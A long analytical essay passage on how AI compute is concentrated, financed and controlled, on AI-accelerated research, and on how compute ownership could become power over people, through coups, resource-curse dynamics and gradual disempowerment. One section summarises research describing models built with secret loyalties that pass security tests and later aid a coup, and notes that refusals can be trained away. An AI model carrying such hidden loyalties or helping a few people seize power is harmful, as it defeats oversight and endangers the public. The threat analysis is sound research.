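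Chips are easier to find in large numbers. At 1.4 kilowatts each, a thousand chips need about as much electricity as a large office building and can go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. The 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 need as much as a small city. Smuggling can therefore supply many modest projects more easily than one enormous cluster.

A developer can also use chips in another country without moving them. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. According to Parekh's account of reports in *The Information*, a technology news site, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. To enforce it, officials need to know who is behind each rental contract. Data-centre operators have that information, or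 could demand it, so the rule depends on their cooperation much more than an export ban does. SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send more chips to the United States, which would increase supply and lower rents there.

### Taking compute and switching it off

Soldiers who captured a granary could eat the grain that night, but those who captured a data centre would need electricity, cooling, replacement parts and staff who knew how to run it. The data might be encrypted, and the owners could cut the site off from the network. The captors could still force the staff to help, or take the chips elsewhere. But it is much easier to stop a data centre from working than to make it work for someone new, so threatening to destroy one may be more effective than threatening to capture it, especially if the cluster is too big to hide.

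Taking compute through the law is more practical, because the staff and the power supply can stay in place. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars with its Nvidia chips as security, so lenders could claim the chips if it stopped paying. A government can also get compute without seizing chips, by giving orders to their owner. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other customers, although other laws and courts limit such orders.

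Operators usually have the most immediate control over computing power. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its storage and AI services, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Two months earlier Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Neither case involved training AI models, but cloud companies rent out AI chips in the same way.

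A grain merchant could refuse to sell more but could not take back what a buyer had already stored. Buyers of compute have no stored supply, and each hour of use requires the operator to keep the machine on and accept the customer's instructions. The operator can therefore end the supply by refusing the next hour. A contract may make that expensive, and a court may reverse it, but the customer goes without compute during the dispute.

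A company that rents chips keeps its model weights. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic owns its models and data, so it could move them to another supplier if SpaceX ended the lease. How much this protects Anthropic depends on whether another supplier has enough suitable chips available. Owning chips and holding a copy of the weights is safest, because then no supplier can cut off access to the chips.

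Owning a chip may not always give a foreign buyer full control of it. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to be able to report their location. Nvidia objected to any move towards remote control and said in August that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. A buyer whose chip needed the maker's permission to keep running would be in much the same position as a tenant.

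## Reinvestment, scale and whether the largest users pull ahead

Chips lose value within a few years, so a developer must keep buying or renting more to hold a lead in compute. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A developer that kept the same chips through two years of such growth would end up with about a ninth of its old share, while a landowner who bought nothing in that time would still own the same share of the valley.

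OpenAI pulled ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, because the company tripled the electrical power its computers could draw and newer chips did more work per watt. Anthropic's compute probably grew even faster.

### How a fifth could become four fifths

Epoch AI worked out where such a gap in growth could lead. Suppose two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so after t years it is

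share = 0.2 × (4/3)^t

If the world starts with 100 units of compute, the amounts are as follows.

| Year | World total | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share | Leaders' share of the year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 71% |
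| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 95% |

The pattern has to end before the sixth year, when the two developers would need more compute than existed. It becomes hard to sustain well before that. Everyone else's stock of compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only by about a quarter in the fifth. Chipmakers would have to sell almost all their output to the two developers or to the companies that rent compute to them. Google and Meta, which own about a third of the world's compute, would have to stop adding compute for their own use or rent most of their new chips to competitors.

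A slightly smaller gap in growth rates gives a very different result. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43 per cent after five years. Epoch AI warns that it has too little evidence to draw stable trend lines, and OpenAI's own plans imply a smaller gap. The company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. With the same gains in chip efficiency as before, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, and its share of the total would rise by about a quarter in two years, compared with nearly 80 per cent at fourfold growth.

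Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its cloud bill was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's in 2025, and at those growth rates the two bills would be equal after about three years. So even if the companies' combined share rose as in the table, they would be rivals of similar size.

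### Money, power and chips

Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year to keep quadrupling the leaders' compute, even allowing for cheaper chips. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it were 1 per cent in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach 8 per cent in 2030 and 16 per cent in 2031, unless the world economy grew much faster than it does now. Epoch AI thinks such growth in spending is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress would continue if spending levelled off, because each year's purchases would still add to the stock of chips for some time.

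So far lenders have been willing to fund compute well before revenue could cover it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for it, $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites.

The loans were cheaper partly because larger companies backed them. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on $24 billion of the chip debt, where Broadcom has agreed to cover losses up to a limit if Anthropic stops paying, and 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not support. On $24 billion, the difference would come to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of it, since the lenders who charge less are also repaid first. Google has made similar promises about the rent on the data centres. A developer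 without such backers would have to pay more or borrow less, which favours developers that big suppliers already want as customers.

Smaller cloud companies may find money harder to raise. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, OpenAI's expansion to 12 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. Both accounts could be right if lenders readily fund a few developers with strong backers but are cautious with everyone else.

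New sites with power take a long time to get, so Anthropic's partners worked with several developers in different places to build in parallel. Their five sites will supply 1.43 gigawatts. OpenAI would need about seven times that amount in two years. If power or chips run short, the world's AI computing power will grow more slowly, and companies that signed contracts early will have an advantage.

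### Compute, revenue and more compute

A developer with more compute can train better models and serve more people, which brings in money for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. The frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026.

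Large developers also have an advantage because the cost of creating a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. If development costs $10 billion, a company with a billion users spends $10 on it per user, and a company with 100 million users spends $100. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Early farmers had no such advantage, since ten times as much land needed ten times as much seed.

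This loop can slow down. Developers have had to multiply their compute, rather than add a fixed amount, to get each further improvement from training. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. It passed $47 billion by May and averaged about $68 billion in the third quarter. That pace would mean roughly fourfold growth over a full year, which is still very fast but no faster than the growth of Anthropic's compute bill.

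### When AI does the research

Compute could bring a larger advantage if AI systems did the research. A developer would then use chips both to train its models and to run the agents that design the next ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

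The 46 per cent covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so agents were not doing nearly half of OpenAI's research. The figure may also understate progress, because people hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. In an earlier OpenAI study reported by Fortune (2026), a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The study also found that in mid-August each researcher was running more experiments, all of which need chips, than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

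METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much this was speeding up Anthropic. Its team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models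 to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

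Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's caution suggests that knowledge still matters a great deal in this competition, since there would be little reason to keep the methods secret if only a shortage of chips held rivals back.

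Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

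### How much work AI must be doing

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasoned backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and because researchers find methods that get more out of each chip. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means research on methods is moving three times as fast.

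Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for their experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery might depend on the square root of each. Without extra compute, doubling the pace would then take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported informally. A tenfold gain would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten researchers in place of one.

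The estimate is very sensitive to METR's figure. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, better methods would have to contribute 1.8 units, and the same reasoning would give a labour gain of a little over three times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had reached a lower figure in July, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and got no help with anything else, an eightfold increase in code would make them √8, or 2.83, times as productive. Kwa's central estimate was lower, about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job. It left out any help with reading, planning or writing, which Cotra's estimate includes.

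Kwa then converted this into research speed with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast. To double research speed, they would have to be 3.52 times as productive. Tripling compute alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast.

Both estimates are higher than sceptics expected. In a March survey, Anthropic employees estimated their own productivity gain at four times, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding weakens those doubts, although the bottom of its range is still compatible with them.

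### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The square-root calculation assumes that extra researchers can always make up for a lack of compute, though at a worsening rate. But if every idea needs a large experiment, a thousand new researchers will spend their time waiting for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as the best objection to the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster on existing hardware.

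The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The square-root formula has an elasticity of 1. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour but the same compute, if both were equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
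| 1 (square-root formula) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis put it at about 2.6. Another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, put it at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Because they had data on only four companies, the result depended largely on their choice of method.

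If the pace of Anthropic's research on methods has tripled, a twofold ceiling is too low. But METR's range is too wide to rule out that ceiling, and Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments.

### From scarce researchers to scarce chips

Early farming societies stayed fairly equal where a shortage of free workers limited production, and became less equal where a shortage of land did. Skilled people have been scarce in AI development too. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very high pay. A company can't own its researchers, who can leave to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did after working at OpenAI.

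Agents are different because they run on chips. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of how this could affect smaller developers. Suppose two companies have equally good researchers but unequal amounts of compute. In the last column of the table, agents do all the research, so a company with half the other's chips also has half its labour.

| Smaller company's compute, compared with the larger | Research speed with equal human staff | Research speed if agents do all the work |
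|---|---|---|
| One half | 73% | 50% |
| One quarter | 54% | 25% |
| One tenth | 35% | 10% |

With human staff, a company with a tenth of the compute could work at about a third of the larger company's speed, but with agents doing everything, it would fall to a tenth. The last column is an extreme case, because ten agents working side by side usually achieve less than one agent working ten times as fast, so a shortage of chips would reduce the smaller company's labour by less than the table shows. The column also applies only if both companies have equally good agents, and a smaller company with better ones could still win.

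AI development has moved part of the way towards this. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and step in when agents get stuck on many of the longer tasks, while agents do a growing share of the rest. The debate over whether researchers can replace chips is mainly about how fast research will go, and matters less for who gains. Whoever has the chips can run more experiments if researchers cannot replace chips, or more researchers if they can and those researchers are agents.

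### What helps smaller developers

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that once took 100,000 chips would take 12,500 two years later. A company that kept the same fleet could therefore train a much better model, even though its share of world compute had shrunk to a ninth. The leaders would have the same methods and far more chips, so they would stay ahead, but their lead would eventually stop mattering for any task of fixed difficulty.

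Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. In May, Epoch AI said open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not too far behind the leaders in quality. Todd expects fierce competition from such models to keep prices below what AI is worth to customers, which would leave the leaders with less money to reinvest. But users of a free model still need chips, and often rent them from the same cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic.

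A developer can also imitate a stronger model through *distillation*, or training on its answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 turning a small Meta model into a passable assistant, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to teach much smaller models to reason. An imitator pays for the examples and the training, but not for developing the stronger model.

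Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. Companies now have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends partly on them. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. If a company keeps its best models for its own research, rivals will have to distill weaker ones, and the gap could widen without outsiders seeing it.

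The largest obstacle to the 84 per cent in Epoch AI's illustration is that other rich companies also want the chips. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic but has been planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Meta signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025 so that it could use more compute than it owns. Google has the most room to shift compute to its own use, because about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. As contracts with outside customers end, it could give those chips to DeepMind, which would increase its own laboratory's share and reduce its competitors' without Google buying more chips.

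## From compute to power over people

Owning compute may let a company decide which AI models exist. The priests and kings who held stored food could also command people, because soldiers and officials ate from the store. Compute can't feed anyone, so if it gives its owners power over society, it will mostly do so by replacing soldiers and officials.

### People who could say no

A ruler who fed soldiers still needed them to obey. Sargon's 5,400 men could have deserted, joined a rival or refused to fight. Modern leaders have the same problem. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them avoided confrontation, and one colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the parliament. Lawmakers got into the chamber, and Yoon, who commanded armed forces of about half a million people, could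 not find a few hundred who would drag them out. The lawmakers voted against martial law, and it was over within about six hours.

Rulers often deal with this risk by promoting loyal people over able ones. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators, almost as a rule, end up without reliable information and surrounded by "loyal yet incompetent subordinates". AI could remove the trade-off between loyalty and ability. Every copy of a model has the same training, so a ruler would need to secure obedience once, not 5,400 times. But a flaw in one copy would also be in all the others, which is a danger for the ruler.

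Today's models refuse some requests, but only because developers train them to, and a developer can train the refusals away. The power to make an AI worker obey therefore belongs to whoever controls its training, which may not be the company that owns the chips.

At the November 2026 rent of about $6.53 an hour, one H200 running all year costs about $57,000, far more than a soldier's barley. But the money goes to the data centre, the power company and the chipmaker. The AI worker on the chip cannot refuse to work until it gets a larger share, or leave as a soldier could to bring in the harvest.

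### Coups with very few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this difference furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs many people to take part and many more to stand aside. The paper argues that once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. A developer could build secret loyalties into its models, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to make plans, design weapons and break into computer systems.

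Compute matters most if a few people keep the best AI for themselves, because the owner of a large share of the world's chips can run many more copies of a model than anyone else. Secret loyalties depend on who trains the model, so a developer that rents all its chips could build them in, but the company that owns the chips probably could not. Only someone who already holds office could replace officials with AI.

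In each case someone must also acquire weapons and put AI in charge of them. A president or defence minister already has an army and can order more machines for it. A chief executive would have to get military robots past buyers who test them, or persuade officials to join in. Control over AI development is therefore a worse starting point for a coup than control over a state, but a person who had both would need far fewer helpers.

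An army would not have to be fully automated for this to matter. Davidson and colleagues note that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. Three battalions of 800 soldiers would make up about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces in 2025. But the rest would still have to stand aside, and they might be less willing to do that for robots than for fellow soldiers.

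The plotters would also have to trust the AI. If they used machines because too few people would join them, they would not have enough people to check the machines. The coup might succeed and leave an AI in charge that nobody could correct.

### Governments that can live without taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry that AI could end investment in ordinary people without anyone plotting to do so. They claim that states and companies invest in people because educated, healthy workers generate more tax and profit, and because workers can threaten to strike, leave or vote a government out. If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, schools and wages stop earning a return. Governments would get their money from AI companies and lose the incentive to look after anyone else.

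Suppose citizens' work supplies 85% of a government's revenue. A general strike threatens that 85%, so the government is better off granting any demand that costs less than the revenue it would lose. If AI companies came to supply 80% and citizens 20%, the same strike would threaten only 20%.

Drago and Laine treat the sources of government revenue as a warning sign. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes averaged 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and governments with oil still need human soldiers and officials.

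They write that AI able to do most jobs looks "a lot more like coal or oil than the plow", because the plough made people more productive, while oil income depends little on people. This contrast is too sharp because, according to Bowles and Fochesato, plough teams also left many hoe farmers with poorer alternatives and turned some into tenants.

The evidence from eastern Congo supports the central idea better. Armed groups could tax coltan as it left the mine, but gold miners could hide their gold, so the groups set up tax offices and courts in the villages to collect from them. AI income might be as easy to tax as coltan, because a few companies earn it at a few large sites. The concentration of compute does matter here, since a tax office could find five companies more easily than a hundred million workers.

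Oil states have developed very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruling elite saw to its survival, arguing that rulers who feared their people spent money on them.

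If that is right, people would become powerless only if they both lost their economic importance and stopped being dangerous to their rulers, so it again matters who controls the police and the army. Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil, and it now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine treat Norway as a rare exception, but many of the countries likely to earn most from AI are also rich democracies.

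Scholars disagree about what the political resource curse is. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner list several versions, not all of them compatible: oil makes governments less democratic, it keeps existing autocracies in power longer, or it makes any government more stable. For a democracy with large AI companies, only the first would be a warning of decline, and the third would be reassuring.

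### Income moving from workers to owners

Both arguments assume that workers will lose economic importance. Economists measure something close to this with the *labour share*, the part of income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and compute.

Suppose workers and AI each earn half of all income, and the amount of AI work then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. The labour share becomes 1 / (1 + 100^((σ − 1)/σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI can replace workers.

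| Elasticity | Labour share | Pay per worker, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 99% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 9% | 5.5 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | Unchanged |

In the third row, workers are more than five times as rich but receive only a tenth of income. They would live well, but a strike would threaten much less of the economy than it does now. A falling labour share is therefore a better sign of lost bargaining power than of poverty.

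Wages could also fall. The table leaves out land and energy, which people and AI would both use. In the village with a fixed amount of land, each extra farmer reduced the harvest per person, and adding copies of an AI model might lower wages in the same way. Partly for this reason, the economist Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

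American workers' share of income is already at a record low. In the nonfarm business sector, it fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It then fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reports Goldman's view that most Americans own too little capital to benefit from this shift.

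AI cannot explain most of this decline. The share had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least nine of the thirteen points were lost long before ChatGPT. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

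The latest figures are harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the share 1.6 per cent lower in the third quarter than a year before, a fall of nearly one percentage point. Haver Analytics, a data company, measures the share differently and finds a fall of about eight points between 2000 and 2022, or roughly a third of a point a year. The recent fall is more than twice as fast, which is consistent with an early effect of AI. But the share has had bad years before, and Haver, with figures up to the first quarter, concluded that the expected AI-driven decline "hasn't happened yet".

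The outcome could also favour workers. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) raised the possibility that AI will make people more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes most.

Even a sharp fall in the labour share would not by itself give power to the owners of compute. Capital income also goes to landlords, oil companies and pension funds. And money brings power over people only if it is spent in ways that secure it. Adam Smith's landowners lost their power when they spent their money on luxuries instead of retainers.

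AI companies have begun to spend on politics. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that campaign groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions in one New York congressional primary, on opposite sides of a debate about AI safety. They regard AI companies' wealth and political influence as the greatest danger from AI, more serious than the data centres that have attracted most of the protest. The two companies' spending partly cancelled out on safety rules, but it would not on a question where their interests agreed, such as a tax on AI computation, which Schneier and Sanders favour.

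### Losing influence with nobody in charge

In the arguments so far, some people gain power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that everyone could lose it. Their reasoning runs in this order:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because nothing works without human labour and thought.
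3. AI that replaces people weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue them more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads, since companies that gain economic power can use it to change laws.
6. People end up unable to affect what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

A government needs clerks to process its orders, police to enforce them and citizens who mostly pay their taxes without being forced. Any of these people can refuse, stall or use discretion. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that needing taxes and soldiers pushed states to become more responsive. They add that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

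AI could gain power over people without anyone wanting it to. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses to one that doesn't, and a government fears falling behind its rivals. This could happen even if ownership of compute isn't concentrated. A thousand competing owners might hand over decisions faster than one, because any that waited would fall behind. In this argument, compute matters because it makes AI labour plentiful and cheap. The argument also requires that organisations give AI authority as well as tasks, and then find that they can't take it back.

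As evidence for their account of the present economy, Kulveit and colleagues say that American workers' share of GDP has been "remarkably stable" at about 60 per cent for over a century. In official business-sector figures, the workers' share has fallen by 13 points since 1960. The two measures cover different things, but the fall makes the claim of stability look weaker. It also shows that people can lose a good deal of their share of income without losing the vote.

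The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. Their society slides towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how often people have organised against new technologies or steered them. He also thinks conflict could come early, because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause upheaval before AI had taken many jobs.

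Schneier and Sanders describe a bipartisan US movement against data centres. It tends to stop early-stage projects, which might never have gone ahead, and to lose against well-funded ones. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build it.

Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people will lose power smoothly, but not to expect their resistance to succeed. Much depends on when they resist. People who object while governments still need their work and obedience can withhold both. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time the loss of power becomes obvious, AI will be predicting protests and shutting them down.

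### Armed forces in late 2026

Governments are quickly automating parts of war. On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed services' drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It will be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). The other eleven are headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as Europe, or a field, such as cyberspace.

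The new command does not exist yet. It is due to start in late 2027, according to Trevithick's *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (2026). Two months after the announcement, leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon effort behind the command, set near-term deadlines in an internal memo, which Vincent made public in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

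Office work is changing too. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial, begun in October, in which AI helps to manage classified information. The officials who ordered it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Even routine administration of this kind can protect the public, because the people who decide what stays secret can object to hiding something. A government that automated all of their work would no longer face those objections.

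Machines have not replaced troops in the field. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, warned in September that troops must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*).

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only drones and ground robots. Soldiers still steered the machines from a distance, and others had to arm, repair and deliver them. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

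Removing the human pilot would take away one person who could refuse an order, but the people who load, launch and maintain the drones could still refuse. Ruling a population also takes different skills from destroying targets. A drone can kill a protester, but it can't search a flat, run a prison or find out which shopkeepers are hiding income. Governments already use AI for part of that work, especially for watching people, but they still need people to do most of the rest. Robots that can do ordinary physical jobs may therefore matter more to a future dictator than better drones.

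### What the owners of compute still depend on

Several companies and at least two rival powers hold large amounts of compute, which limits the power of any one of them. Google could not easily use AI against the American government while Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI were selling that government their own. But rivalry between owners does not always protect everyone else. More than a dozen Mesopotamian city-states competed with one another, and each still ruled its own farmers. The farmers gained from this competition only if they could move to another city. Businesses can often switch AI suppliers, but few people can move to another country, and a government could buy from every supplier at once.

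Owners of compute also need people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. The staff were supporting their boss, but they could use the same threat against one who was planning something illegal. The threat would be weaker if AI agents did most of the research.

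Electricity and spare parts are harder to do without. The grid workers, chip factories and repair crews that a large cluster needs mostly work for somebody other than its owner. An owner who tried to defy a government would depend on suppliers that the government could order to stop supplying the cluster. An owner with the government's support would not have this problem.

Companies have no army or courts of their own. When the Chinese billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, officials stopped the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, days before it was due to raise about $37 billion, and he disappeared from public view for months. He controlled one of the largest technology businesses in the world but couldn't stop the state from intervening in it. Technology companies in the United States have much more protection, but it comes from the government's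 own courts. Owners of compute are therefore more likely to gain power over people by working with a government than by defeating one. The armed group that taxed 38,480 adults in eastern Congo did so without a government's permission, but only where the government had lost control.

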